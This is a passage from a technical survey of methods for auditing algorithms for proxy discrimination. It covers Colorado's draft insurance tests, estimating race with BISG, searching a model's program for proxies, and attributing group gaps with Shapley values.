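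They considered two explanations. The forest might be inferring race from the other inputs, which they call triangulation, or it might just be more flexible. If the risk of default rises sharply below a certain income, a model that can capture that rise will predict a higher risk for people with very low incomes. This will affect some racial groups more than others even if race has no bearing on default.

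Adding race to the simpler model provided at most about 8% of the forest's gain in accuracy, and flexibility accounted for the rest. If triangulation explained the forest's advantage, adding race should have provided much of that gain. Fuster and colleagues then simulated a market in which competing lenders set interest rates using each model. With the forest, slightly more borrowers could get a loan, and the racial gap in acceptance narrowed slightly. But differences in interest rates widened between and within groups, and Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from the forest. These changes also came mainly from flexibility.

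An auditor looking only for proxies would therefore have missed most of the new model's effect on borrowers. But the result may not hold for lenders that use more unusual data, since the inputs in this study were mostly standard facts about the borrower and the loan. Data on shopping or phone use might make race easier to infer.

### Testing the price itself

Colorado has proposed a version of the test that uses an insurer's own decisions as the outcome. The Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) summarises a law against insurers using outside data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other attributes. The state's insurance division published a draft test for life insurers on 27 September 2023, according to Locke Lord's *Colorado Exposes Draft Life Insurance AI Data Testing Regulations for Unfair Discrimination*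 (2023). Insurers would have to run it every year, as Mayer Brown (2023) noted. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, describe its main steps:

1. Regress approvals or premiums on race, with a few approved control variables if the insurer wishes. The insurer passes if no racial difference is statistically significant at the 5% level.
2. Check the size of any significant difference. The insurer still passes if it is below 5 percentage points for approvals or 5% of the average premium.
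3. Regress the same outcome on traditional underwriting factors and on the newer, non-traditional variables, with and without race. If a non-traditional variable's coefficient shifts, it may be contributing to unfair discrimination.

Colorado has not adopted the test. In October 2025 the Colorado Division of Insurance excused life insurers from describing such testing in their reports for 2024 and 2025, but expected it in later ones (*Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004*, 2025). The division reissued the bulletin on 10 June 2026. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the new version excuses life, car and health insurers until a testing rule exists. The state's other rules on outside data still apply, and the Casualty Actuarial Society notes that they have covered car and health insurers since October 2025.

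The third step is seriously flawed as a way to detect inference about race. In the first insurance example, the price is 120 in North and 180 in South, so postcode explains it perfectly. Adding group membership to a regression of price on postcode therefore leaves the postcode coefficient at 60, even though all of it comes from inference about group. The Federal Trade Commission could detect proxies because it used actual claims, which race might help to explain. But race cannot help to explain a price that depends only on the model's inputs once the regression includes all those inputs in the right form. The coefficients can shift only if the regression omits some of the insurer's inputs or misrepresents their effect, for example by fitting a straight line to a curve, so an auditor who reproduces the insurer's model more accurately is less likely to find a proxy.

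Huang and Hooker address a different problem with testing prices, that of judging whether a shift is statistically significant. A pricing algorithm always gives the same customer the same quote, so the errors in an audit regression come from the regression's failure to match the algorithm, not from chance. This makes the usual standard errors wrong, sometimes too large and sometimes too small. The two regressions being compared also use the same prices, so their coefficients tend to vary together. An auditor who treats the coefficients as independent will greatly overstate the uncertainty of the shift.

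Huang and Hooker tested their correction on car insurance quotes that ProPublica had collected from 34 Illinois insurers for one imaginary driver in 923 ZIP codes. They measured how far the coefficient on local claims costs shifted when they added an indicator for areas where at least half the residents were not white. None of the 34 shifts was significant under the independence formula, but all were under the corrected formula, because the standard errors were 92% smaller on average. Sixteen shifts also exceeded 10% of the original coefficient, a threshold that Huang and Hooker chose themselves. The shift for one insurer, Farmers Automobile, was 22.2%. The commission had avoided the independence assumption in 2007 by calculating the difference between its two models on 500 resampled data sets.

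The Illinois results do not establish that 16 insurers infer race. The audit used only a couple of risk controls and omitted many of the insurers' own pricing factors, and shifts appear when such factors are left out. Its data on race and risk also described areas rather than individual drivers. Huang and Hooker present the exercise as an illustration of the method, and the insurance industry disputes ProPublica's original analysis. The simpler comparison of prices is easier to interpret. After allowing for local claims costs and whether an area was in Chicago, every insurer charged more in majority-minority areas, by $34 to $158 a year.

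Huang and Hooker also object to the first step of Colorado's draft, because an insurer can pass if it has too little data for a difference to be statistically significant. They would require the whole confidence interval for the price gap to lie within the permitted range. If the interval were too wide to show whether the gap is within that range, the result would be "insufficient information", and the insurer would have to collect more data. All 34 Illinois insurers failed this standard.

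### When race is missing

The main objection to all these methods is that they need data on race, which many firms lack or are not allowed to collect. The usual reply is to estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Colorado's draft allows the version that also uses first names. However, errors in the estimates carry over into the regression.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, show that when an auditor replaces true race with estimated labels, each group's coefficient becomes a mixture of the true effects for several groups. Suppose the labels in the insurance example are right for 90% of each group, regardless of postcode. People labelled A will cost 110 on average and people labelled B 190, so the gap appears to be 80 when it is 100. The coefficient-shift test is affected more, because adding the labels to the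 regression of cost on postcode reduces the postcode's coefficient from 60 to 28, when it should fall to 0. The auditor would conclude that almost half of the price difference reflected a real difference between the postcodes.

In practice the errors also depend on where people live, since BISG uses the address. If an auditor estimated race from postcode alone, the estimate would depend entirely on the postcode, and no regression could separate the two. Xin and colleagues used North Carolina voter records that include self-reported race, linked to car-insurance premiums, and found that BISG's errors varied with an area's racial composition and economic conditions. The errors were also correlated with the part of the price that the audit could not explain, so estimated disparities could be too large or too small. Earlier lending studies that they review also found errors in both directions,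 so an auditor cannot simply adjust every estimate upwards.

Methods that correct for this, such as McCartan's, require other assumptions. McCartan's assumes that a person's surname doesn't help predict the outcome once we know their race, location and other recorded characteristics. Kallus and colleagues instead calculate the range of disparities consistent with the available data. This represents the uncertainty better, but the range may be too wide to decide a case.

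Another approach is to use the racial composition of areas without assigning a race to anyone. In *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions*, Sandy, Chance and colleagues (2025) test whether an area's racial composition predicts the credit scores of about 500,000 people in North Carolina. They use the racial mix of mortgage applicants as well as that of residents, because people who seek credit may differ from their neighbours. But this test cannot show whether a score reflects a person's race or something else about the area. Courts may not accept such evidence either. In *Cherry v. Amoco Oil* (1980), which Sandy and colleagues cite, the plaintiff compared credit acceptance rates with the non-white share of the population across Atlanta's ZIP codes, and the court held that this did not establish even an initial case of discrimination.

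With the averaged price, the insurer uses group membership to estimate costs but does not need to know a new customer's group to quote a price. Lindholm and colleagues have also proposed a neural network that can learn from records in which only some customers' groups are known. An insurer could then rely on customers who volunteer the information, although they may differ from those who don't.

A regulator may also be able to obtain data on race, as the Federal Trade Commission did from Social Security records. This seems the strongest reply, since the firm never has to ask its customers about race. The commission's data had gaps, because the commission needed details from credit reports to find people in those records. It estimated that it could not find a credit report for 9.7% of Black people and 7.8% of white people, so its main analysis of credit scores and race mostly excluded people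 without a credit history.

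## Searching a model's internal calculations for proxies

An auditor who can read a model's code can look for the step that uses a proxy. Datta and colleagues treat a model as a program made of smaller calculations. They search it for any calculation whose result is associated with the protected attribute and affects the model's decision. The calculation might be a single input, a combination of inputs, or a check that uses only part of an input, such as the last digit of a postcode. The search requires people's inputs and protected attributes, but not the outcomes the model tries to predict.

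### How the search works

The search measures association with the normalised mutual information described earlier, which is high only if the calculation's result and the attribute predict each other. Suppose a city has 200 postcodes of equal size, 100 where everyone belongs to group A and 100 where everyone belongs to group B. A postcode reveals a person's group with certainty, but knowing the group still leaves 100 possible postcodes, so the score is only 0.13. A check for whether the postcode is one of group A's 100 would score 1. The search is therefore much more likely to report such a check than the postcode itself.

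Tschantz notes that this can seem counterintuitive, since a proxy is meant to predict the attribute, not the other way round. In the earlier example of a gym with segregated changing rooms, a person's locker number reveals their sex but would not count as a proxy for it. Datta and colleagues answer that a program can derive a proxy from the locker number by using it to work out which room the person was in.

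Influence is the chance that changing a calculation's result changes the decision. The auditor picks two people at random, and replaces the calculation's result for the first person with its result for the second, keeping everything else about the first person the same. If p₁ is the calculation, p₂ is the rest of the program, and X and X′ are the two people's inputs, then:

influence = Pr[p₂(X, p₁(X)) ≠ p₂(X, p₁(X′))]

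A model has (ε, δ)-proxy use if it contains a calculation with an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ. The auditor chooses both thresholds.

The invented lender's model is a short program. If the applicant lives in North, it approves; otherwise, if the applicant has a high income, it approves; otherwise, it refuses. The search has four steps:

1. List every calculation in the program, from single inputs up to the program as a whole. If a calculation occurs in several places, consider every combination of those places.
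2. Run each calculation on people's records and measure its association with the protected attribute.
3. Measure its influence by swapping results between pairs of people.
4. Report each calculation that reaches both thresholds, and where it is in the program.

| Calculation | Association | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the applicant live in North? | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Does the applicant have a high income? | 0 | 0.25 |
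| The whole decision | 0.05 | 0.375 |

The postcode check has an influence of 0.25 because it affects the outcome only for the half of applicants with low incomes, and a second person drawn at random lives in the other postcode half the time. If the auditor sets ε at 0.15 and δ at 0.2, the search reports only this check. The decision as a whole is less closely associated with group than the postcode is, because the decision also depends on income.

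Datta and colleagues prove that the search finds every calculation in the program that meets their definition. Comparing every pair among 1,000 applicants would take a million comparisons for each calculation, but a random sample of about 740 pairs is enough to estimate the calculation's influence to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, however many applicants there are.

Checking so many calculations is also likely to produce false alarms, so Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) repeated the search on different parts of the data and confirmed each finding on records they had held back. Their companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, applies the same method to privacy. They trained a decision tree to predict income in the Adult dataset without using marital status. The search found that relationship to the householder was a strong proxy for marital status. When they deleted that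 input and trained a new tree, the search found another proxy, a combination of age, sex and capital losses that an auditor checking only one input at a time could easily have missed.

### What outcome statistics miss

Datta and colleagues justify looking inside the program with an example of masked redlining. A lender wants to lend only to white people and uses postcodes to identify them. To hide this, it also approves people of other races who have shown little interest in a loan and will probably turn it down.

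Suppose that postcodes predict race perfectly and that half of each racial group is keen to borrow. The lender approves keen applicants from white postcodes and reluctant applicants from Black postcodes. It therefore approves half of each group, so approval rates are equal and the decisions alone give no information about applicants' race. But no keen Black applicant can get a loan. The search would find the postcode check, which has an association of 1 with race and an influence of 0.5 on the decision.

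A second lender approves everyone from one white postcode and one Black postcode, perhaps because both are suburbs. Its approval rates are also 50% for each group, and its applicants' postcodes reveal race as well as the first lender's do. However, its program checks whether someone lives in a suburb, which has no association with race. Approval rates and tests of the inputs would not distinguish the two lenders, but the search would. An auditor could also expose the first lender by comparing approval rates among keen applicants alone, which would be 100% for one group and 0% for the other. The auditor would need a record of who was keen and a reason to look at it.

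Equal outcomes can also conceal a proxy when an organization has adjusted its results to close a gap. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* describes a hypothetical police force that lowers the risk scores of some members of a disadvantaged race until the group averages match. Members whose scores it did not lower are no better off, and the new model still contains the original one. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court similarly held that equal overall results are not a complete defence to a disparate-impact claim.

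Datta and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the promotion exams behind *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven's fire department refused to promote anyone because too few minority candidates had qualified. The association with race was 0.044 for the whole promotion rule, 0.051 for its lieutenant branch and 0.060 for its captain branch. These differences are small for a data set of 118 people, so this real case is weaker evidence for the method than the invented lenders are.

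### Why it matters how the program is written

It would be simpler to define proxy use by what a model does, without considering how someone wrote it. Datta and colleagues prove that no such definition can meet four conditions that all seem reasonable:

- If the protected attribute is itself an input and affects the output, the model has proxy use.
- If a model has proxy use, it still does when it calculates one of its inputs exactly from the others instead of receiving it.
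- Adding or removing an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- If the inputs are independent of the protected attribute, the model does not have proxy use.

The proof in the companion paper uses three binary variables, which can be pictured as a person's group, a coin toss and a code. The code is the same as the toss for members of group A and the opposite for members of group B. A model receives the code and the group and works out the toss from them. Because it uses the group, it has proxy use under the first condition, even if it also receives the toss and ignores it.

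Now the model can calculate the code from the toss and the group, and under the second condition it still has proxy use. But it only scrambles the toss according to group and then unscrambles it. The group no longer affects the output, so the third condition allows its removal. The remaining model receives a coin toss and returns it. The fourth condition rules out proxy use in this model, which contradicts the other three.

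Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by examining the program's text. A program that scrambles and unscrambles the toss gives each person the same result as one that just returns the toss, but only the first has proxy use, because it contains an influential calculation involving the group.

This means that rewriting a model can hide a proxy from the search. Suppose the invented lender sorts its applicants into four segments, one for each combination of postcode and income, and gives the model only the segment number. The model refuses one segment and approves the other three, so every applicant gets the same decision as before. The segment number's association with group is only 0.10, and the decision's is still 0.05. If ε is 0.15, the search finds nothing unless the auditor also includes the code that created the segments in the search. Datta and colleagues assume that the model's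 owner is cooperating, and say that someone could deliberately evade the search.

Their software treats some equivalent ways of writing a calculation as the same. For example, it ignores the order of terms in a sum, so in a sum of three terms it can find a proxy formed by the first and third.

A related difficulty is that a test for proxies can depend on how a model treats people who do not exist. In the German Credit dataset, no single woman had applied for a loan to buy a car, so a model could treat such women in any way without changing its decision for anyone in the data. In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) prove that when a proxy of this kind exists, one can build two models that agree on every real person, even though only one of them ever changes its decision when the protected attribute alone changes. Datta and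 colleagues' measure of influence can also depend on imaginary people, since giving one person another's result may create a combination that never occurs.

Sonna and Grastien's solution is to look for sets of facts that guarantee a decision for every real person who shares them, and that would lose this guarantee if any one fact were removed. If such a set leaves out gender but applies only to men, they call it a factor of proxy discrimination. In their example, a man's approval follows from his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, and the facts that he is single and borrowing to buy a car. Because of those last two facts, only men fit this explanation.

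This method finds a proxy in an individual decision, but it requires a rule with no exceptions. Just one woman who applied for a car loan would invalidate the finding, and the data may lack such a case by chance. The finding also doesn't show that women fare worse, because they may qualify on other grounds. Sonna and Grastien therefore propose matching qualifications that are equivalent across groups, though someone has to decide which ones are equivalent.

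### Proxies in linear regression

A linear regression multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the resulting terms. Any subset of these terms could be a proxy, so a model with 90 inputs has about 10²⁷ subsets to check. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson replace this search with an optimisation problem that a computer can solve in under a second.

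They begin with a broader definition of a calculation, which they call a component:

P = α₁β₁X₁ + α₂β₂X₂ + … + αₙβₙXₙ

The β's are the model's coefficients, and each α is the fraction of its term that the component includes, from 0 to 1. A component's association is its squared correlation with the protected attribute, and its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the model's output.

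Partial weights can reveal a proxy that whole terms would miss. Suppose a score is the sum of two inputs. The first is group membership plus random noise with the same variance, and the second is that noise multiplied by −2. The first input has an association of 0.5 with group, the second has none, and their sum has an association of 0.5. But adding only half of the second input to the first cancels the noise and leaves only group membership, which has an association of 1 and an influence of 0.5. One could object that the model never performs this calculation, since nothing in it halves the second input. Yeom and colleagues' definition gives up the link to the program's text so that it does not depend on how someone grouped the terms.

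One method for finding proxies is to set a minimum association with the protected attribute and search for the component with the greatest influence that meets it. Geometrically, each variable is an arrow whose length is its standard deviation, and the angle between two arrows represents the correlation between their variables. Components that meet the minimum lie inside one of two cones around the protected attribute's arrow, one for positive correlation and one for negative. Longer arrows have more influence, so the search looks for the longest arrow in each cone.

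This exact problem isn't convex, so standard methods may fail to find the best answer. Yeom and colleagues also solve a convex version, which replaces the length of the combined arrow with the sum of the lengths of its parts. The combined arrow is never longer than this sum, so the convex version overestimates influence. If it finds no proxy, there is none, but if it finds one, the auditor has to calculate the component's actual influence, which was usually a third or a quarter of the estimate in their tests on Chicago data.

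One of their two tests used Communities and Crime, a public data set covering 1,994 US communities. They trained a model to predict each community's violent crime rate from 90 inputs, after removing those that measured race directly. The protected attribute was the difference between the Black and white percentages of the population. Its association was 0.48 with the actual crime rate but 0.65 with the model's predictions.

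The search found a proxy made up of 58 inputs, with an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. The strongest single input had an association of only 0.73. Another component had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5. An influence this large is possible because other parts of the model cancel most of the component's variation. These results show that proxies can be spread over many inputs. However, each row of data describes a whole community, and a model that scored individuals might contain much weaker proxies for race.

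Their other test concerned the Strategic Subject List, a score that Chicago's police used to estimate a person's risk of being the victim or perpetrator of a shooting. The model's creator said it avoided variables that could lead to discrimination. Yeom and colleagues had no access to the model, so they trained a linear regression on the records of 290,085 people to reproduce its scores from the same eight inputs. The table shows the greatest influence they found for a race proxy at each minimum level of association with race.

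| Minimum association | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest influence | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.008 |

The proxies for gender were even weaker. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05. An association of 0.05 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.22. The model has no race proxy when both thresholds are 0.05, but it has one when the association threshold is lowered to 0.03.

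These figures describe the stand-in model, which explained about 80% of the variance in the police scores. A linear model cannot reproduce a sudden jump in the score or an effect that depends on two inputs together, so it could miss a proxy in the remaining 20%. The result is encouraging evidence, but it does not rule out a proxy in the police model.

### Exempting an input

A firm may have a good reason to use an input that is associated with race. Yeom and colleagues let the auditor name one exempt input. A proxy is then excused if it stops being a proxy when the exempt input is removed, and if its association with the protected attribute is not much higher than that of the exempt input alone. The second condition prevents a proxy from being excused when a harmless-looking input combines with the exempt one to make a much stronger proxy.

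Gang membership had the strongest association with race of the Chicago model's eight inputs, and it is a plausible cause of involvement in violence. Exempting it left no proxy with an association of 0.033 or more, so much of the proxy use came from that input. The exemption does not address whether the police had good grounds for recording someone as a gang member. In Communities and Crime, exempting any one input made little difference because others could take its place.

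*Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) allows any number of exempt inputs. An employer might exempt a coding test but not reference letters, for instance. The method does not require the auditor to read the program. The paper defines total disparity as the information about the protected attribute that the output provides together with a person's underlying characteristics, such as ability, which the attribute does not affect.

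Suppose a company shows a programming job advert only to men with high skill and women with low skill, and half of each sex has high skill. Whether a person sees the advert reveals nothing about their sex unless their skill is also known, in which case it reveals their sex completely. The total disparity is therefore 1 bit, though comparing how often men and women see the advert would show no disparity. Dutta and colleagues then divide the disparity into the part explained by exempt inputs and the rest. They count information about the attribute as non-exempt if it is revealed only by combining exempt and non-exempt inputs.

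The main drawback is that the auditor usually cannot observe underlying characteristics such as ability and so needs a causal model of how people's inputs arise. Dutta and colleagues prove that no measure calculated from observed data alone can meet all six of their conditions for a good measure of non-exempt disparity. They offer simpler measures that meet some of these conditions.

Dutta and colleagues' method also gives a different result from the program search when proxies cancel out. Suppose interviewers give men higher scores than equally able women, and a model subtracts exactly this advantage, leaving a measure of ability. Datta and colleagues would report proxy use, since the correction depends on sex and changes the result. Dutta and colleagues would find no disparity, since changing someone's sex while keeping their ability the same makes no difference. Which answer is more suitable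 depends on whether someone objects to any use of sex in the decision or only to its effect.

### Judging what the search finds

People must still judge the proxy uses that the program search finds. Datta and colleagues count proxy use as discrimination only if a "normative judgment oracle" finds it inappropriate. In a large company, this oracle would probably be a team of lawyers, ethicists and engineers. The search shows them the exact calculation they need to judge.

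In one of Datta and colleagues' examples, short study time was a proxy for alcohol use in a model that predicted which students would get poor grades. They considered this acceptable because studying is clearly relevant to grades. They were more concerned about a model for targeting contraceptive adverts in Indonesia, which used education in a way that was closely associated with religion. In models for advertising credit cards, they thought it reasonable to use income but perhaps not the number of children in a family, although both were proxies for health.

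The search cannot make these judgements, partly because it does not test why an input predicts the outcome. The two car insurers in the previous section charged identical prices, one because it inferred group membership from postcode and the other because South had more dangerous roads. The search would report the same proxy in both pricing programs, so an auditor would need claims data to tell them apart.

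Influence also doesn't show who is worse off, because it counts every changed decision, whether from approval to refusal or the reverse. Weerts and colleagues say that legal claims are most likely to succeed when the claimant can show that a proxy led to a worse outcome for them. With the invented lender, a low-income member of group B who lives in South could show this, because the model would have approved the same person in North, but a high-income neighbour could not, even though the model contains the same proxy.

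### Larger models

The program search works best on models with few calculations. In tests by Datta and colleagues, the running time grew in proportion to the number of calculations. A decision tree has a manageable number, but in a logistic regression the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The same is true of the linear models that Yeom and colleagues studied. Yeom and colleagues' convex search solves this problem for linear regression, but it requires the model to be a simple sum.

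Neural networks are much harder to search. A network can be written as a program of the kind that Datta and colleagues search, but the program would be impractically large. Information about race could also be spread over many calculations that each have little influence but together have a lot. The search can combine terms in a sum, or repeated copies of a calculation in different trees of a random forest, but it doesn't combine different calculations scattered through a program. A network could therefore contain a powerful proxy without any single step reaching the thresholds.

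Attribution methods divide a model's output among its inputs, so no one has to read the program, while probes test whether the protected attribute can be predicted from a network's internal activations. Weerts and colleagues illustrate a difficulty with attribution using a model that judges people from photographs. A saliency map can identify the pixels where a small change would most affect the prediction. But the same pixels may carry information about skin colour, lighting and facial expression, so the map does not show how much of their influence comes from skin colour.

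## Attributing decisions, and gaps between groups, to inputs

Attribution methods can divide a model's output among its inputs, and they can do the same with the gap between two groups. Most only require the auditor to run the model on altered records and see what changes, so they work on a large neural network as well as on the invented lender's short program.

### Changing one input at a time

Permutation importance is the simplest of these methods. The auditor shuffles one input's values among the people in the data, runs the model again and measures how much accuracy it loses. If nobody knows the true outcomes, the auditor can measure the share of decisions that change instead. For the invented lender, shuffling either postcode or income changes about 25% of decisions, the same as each input's influence in the program search. This result does not show which of the two inputs produces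 the 30-point gap between groups A and B.

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, measure an input's influence by replacing its value with a random draw from the population, leaving the other inputs alone, and recording the change in a quantity of interest. The auditor chooses this quantity, which could be one person's decision, a group's approval rate or the gap between two groups. In the invented lender's case, random postcodes give both groups an approval rate of 75%. This removes the 30-point gap, so the postcode's influence on the gap is 30 points. Random incomes leave the gap unchanged, so income has no influence on it.

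The results on real data were less consistent. In a model that predicted income in the Adult dataset, replacing marital status with random values narrowed the gap between men and women by 9 points, while randomizing sex itself narrowed it by 7. Randomizing relationship to the householder widened the gap by 9 points, although that input is the strongest proxy for sex in the data. In a second model, which predicted arrests, randomizing drug history widened the racial gap by 8 points, so using drug history had made the model's decisions more equal even though it was correlated with race.

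Datta, Sen and Zick also trained models without sex as an input. Sex then had zero influence by definition, but the disparity remained, and in a decision tree it rose from 0.302 to 0.377. An auditor who measures only the influence of the protected attribute will therefore miss every proxy for it.

### Shapley values

Changing one input at a time also fails when either of two inputs is enough for the decision. If an applicant lives in North and has a high income, either fact is enough for the invented lender to approve them. Changing only the postcode or only the income never affects this decision, so neither input appears to matter. Datta, Sen and Zick found that for more than half of the 19,537 people they evaluated in the Adult data, no single input had any influence on the outcome.

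They therefore change sets of inputs and combine the results using the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its players. For input i in a model with n inputs, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that does not include i. Here v(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S are known, so the last bracket is the change in that average when i also becomes known. The factorials give equal weight to every order in which the inputs could become known.

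For example, the invented lender refuses a low-income applicant from South. Without any information about the applicant, the chance of approval is 75%. Learning the postcode first lowers it to 50%, and then learning the income lowers it to 0, so the postcode contributes −25 points and income −50. If income comes first, the postcode contributes −50 points and income −25. Each input's Shapley value is the average of its two contributions, −37.5 points, and together they account for the full drop of 75 points.

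The Shapley value is the only method that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the total, inputs that always contribute equally get equal shares, and an input's share grows if its contributions grow. The number of possible orderings of the inputs increases extremely quickly with the number of inputs, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. The best-known package is SHAP.

### Splitting the gap between groups

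Shapley values for individuals can also explain a gap between groups. Each person's values, one per input, add up to the difference between that person's outcome and the overall average. If an auditor averages each input's values within each group and subtracts one group's averages from the other's, the differences add up to the gap.

| Points | Postcode's share | Income's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
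| North, high income | +12.5 | +12.5 | +25 |
| North, low income | +37.5 | −12.5 | +25 |
| South, high income | −12.5 | +37.5 | +25 |
| South, low income | −37.5 | −37.5 | −75 |
| Average in group A | +15 | 0 | +15 |
| Average in group B | −15 | 0 | −15 |

Postcode accounts for all 30 points of the gap between the groups. Income affects decisions about individual applicants just as much, but it helps and harms the two groups equally.

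SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* tests this method on simulated credit data in which men and women are equally likely to default. When the simulation under-reports women's incomes, the model rates women as riskier, and the method attributes most of the gap to reported income. An auditor would see the same result if women really did earn less, so they cannot tell from the attribution whether the incomes were misreported or really differ.

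A second simulation under-reports women's defaults in the training data, which produces no gap at first because none of the inputs reveals sex. A gap appears when the model is also given a "brand X purchase score", which is correlated with sex but has nothing to do with default, and the attribution assigns the gap to that score. If the simulation also under-reports women's job histories, the two errors roughly cancel out and the overall gap disappears, but the purchase score and job history still have large shares in opposite directions. Adding sex as an input then moves the purchase score's share to sex and leaves job history's share unchanged. This indicates that the first error is in the recorded defaults and the second is in the job-history data.

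*Explainability for fair machine learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar split to show what happens when a model stops using a protected attribute. They retrained a model on the Adult data so that sex no longer affected its output. The share of the gap assigned to sex fell to zero, but the shares assigned to marital status and relationship rose, and the gap only fell from 0.193 to 0.184. The original and retrained models made the same prediction for more than 98% of people. A model's owner can manipulate standard explanations to hide a proxy or a protected attribute, but Begley and colleagues point out that the shares of a gap must add up to the gap.

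Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, added significance tests, which help an auditor judge whether a share could be due to chance. On census income data, they attributed unfairness between men and women to age, working hours and marital status. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) argues that splitting a gap ignores causal relations between inputs. For instance, if living in South made it harder to earn a high income, some of the share attributed to income would be due to postcode.

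### An input that the model ignores

Suppose the lender's files also record which supermarket loyalty card each applicant holds. Everyone in North has a red card and everyone in South has a blue one. The model ignores the card, but the auditor may still attribute part of the gap to it, depending on how they fill in the inputs that are not in S when calculating v(S).

Interventional Shapley values fill in the unknown inputs with values drawn from the whole population. If only the card is known, the postcode is equally likely to be North or South, so the chance of approval is 75% whatever the card's colour. The card's share is therefore zero, and all 30 points are attributed to the postcode.

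Conditional Shapley values fill in the missing inputs using data from people who share the known ones. A red card then implies a North postcode, which raises the chance of approval to 100%. Card and postcode provide the same information, so they get 15 points each. Conditional values can also assign part of the gap to group membership, which the model never receives. If the auditor lists membership as an input instead of the card, membership gets the same 15 points.

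Adding the card also changes individual explanations. For the refused applicant from South, the conditional shares are about −17 points each for postcode and card, and −42 for income. Income's share was −37.5 before, although neither the applicant's income nor the model has changed.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that interventional Shapley values describe how the prediction would change if someone set an input to another value, while conditional Shapley values describe how the expected prediction changes when someone observes the input. The paper recommends that anyone who publishes Shapley values state which kind they used.

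The theory behind SHAP originally called for conditional values, but its software approximated them with interventional ones, which are easier to calculate. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional values are the correct ones. Their main example has the same structure as the loyalty card example, with two identical inputs and a model that uses only one of them. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output. Changing the card colour in someone's file does not change the postcode in that file. To measure one input's effect, an auditor should therefore set that input by hand and leave the others alone, even if the corresponding facts are closely correlated in the world.

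Conditional values give the card a share even though the model doesn't use it, because the card reveals the postcode and so changes v. Shapley values are supposed to give nothing to an input that contributes nothing, but Janzing and colleagues explain that this guarantee concerns contributions to v, not to the model.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious difficulties with both choices. Like the influence measure in the program search, interventional values can depend on imaginary people, such as someone with a red card who lives in South. This is harmless when the model ignores the card, but a trained model that uses both inputs could return almost anything for such a person. Conditional values avoid these cases but require a second model of how the inputs are related, which may be wrong. Begley and colleagues consider conditional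 values more natural but use interventional ones in their formulas for clarity.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which uses known real-world causes and separates an input's direct effect from its effect through other inputs. If the supermarket issues cards according to address, giving someone a different card would not change where they live, so the card would get no attribution. The result depends on having the right causal graph, the subject of the next section.

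The choice matters most when two models reach the same decisions using different proxies. Suppose a second lender's model uses the card and ignores postcode, but makes the same decision as the first lender's model for every real applicant. Interventional values assign all 30 points to postcode in the first model and to the card in the second, whereas conditional values assign 15 points to each input in both models. A regulator who wants to know whether a lender uses postcodes needs the interventional values. These are also the better measure of proxy use in general, because deleting the ignored input would not change the model's decisions, but they do not measure proxy capacity.

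For auditors who cannot run the model on altered records, *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) proposes measuring the information about the protected attribute that an input shares with the decisions. The paper calls this a "potential" contribution. The ignored card and the postcode would get the same score, because nothing in the data distinguishes them.

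### Removing every trace of an attribute

Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, measure how far a model depends on an attribute that it may never receive. They build on the principle behind Feldman and colleagues' certification test, that an attribute has no influence if nobody can predict it from the inputs. The method has three steps:

1. For each of the other inputs, compare how its values are distributed in each group.
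2. Change the values as little as possible so that the distributions match. With two groups and a numerical input such as income, someone at the 30th percentile of their group gets the average of the two groups' 30th percentiles.
3. Run the existing model on the altered data, without retraining it, and measure the loss of accuracy or the share of predictions that change.

In the invented lender's data, this means moving 150 members of A from North to South and 150 members of B from South to North, so that half of each group lives in North. If income plays no part in who moves, half of the 300 people moved have low incomes and get a different decision. Group membership therefore influences 150 of the 1,000 decisions, or 15%. If the lender approved people on income alone, the same moves would change no decisions, so the result depends on the model's use of a proxy as well as the proxy's capacity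 to predict group membership.

The method would treat the loyalty card as conditional values do, because it can assign influence to an input that the model doesn't use. Adler and colleagues tested it on artificial data with inputs A, 2A and −A. A decision tree used only A and was always right. Removing the traces of A reduced its accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing, and removing those of either unused input reduced it to 53%. An older method that measures only direct influence correctly showed that the tree did not use the other two inputs.

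On the Adult data, removing the traces of sex changed 13% of a decision tree's predictions, and removing those of race changed 8%, the two smallest effects among 14 inputs. Both figures may be underestimates, because the method adjusts one input at a time and can leave behind information that only a combination of inputs reveals. The method also counts every use of the traces it removes, whatever the reason, so like the program search it could not distinguish between the two car insurers.

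### Predicting group membership from explanations

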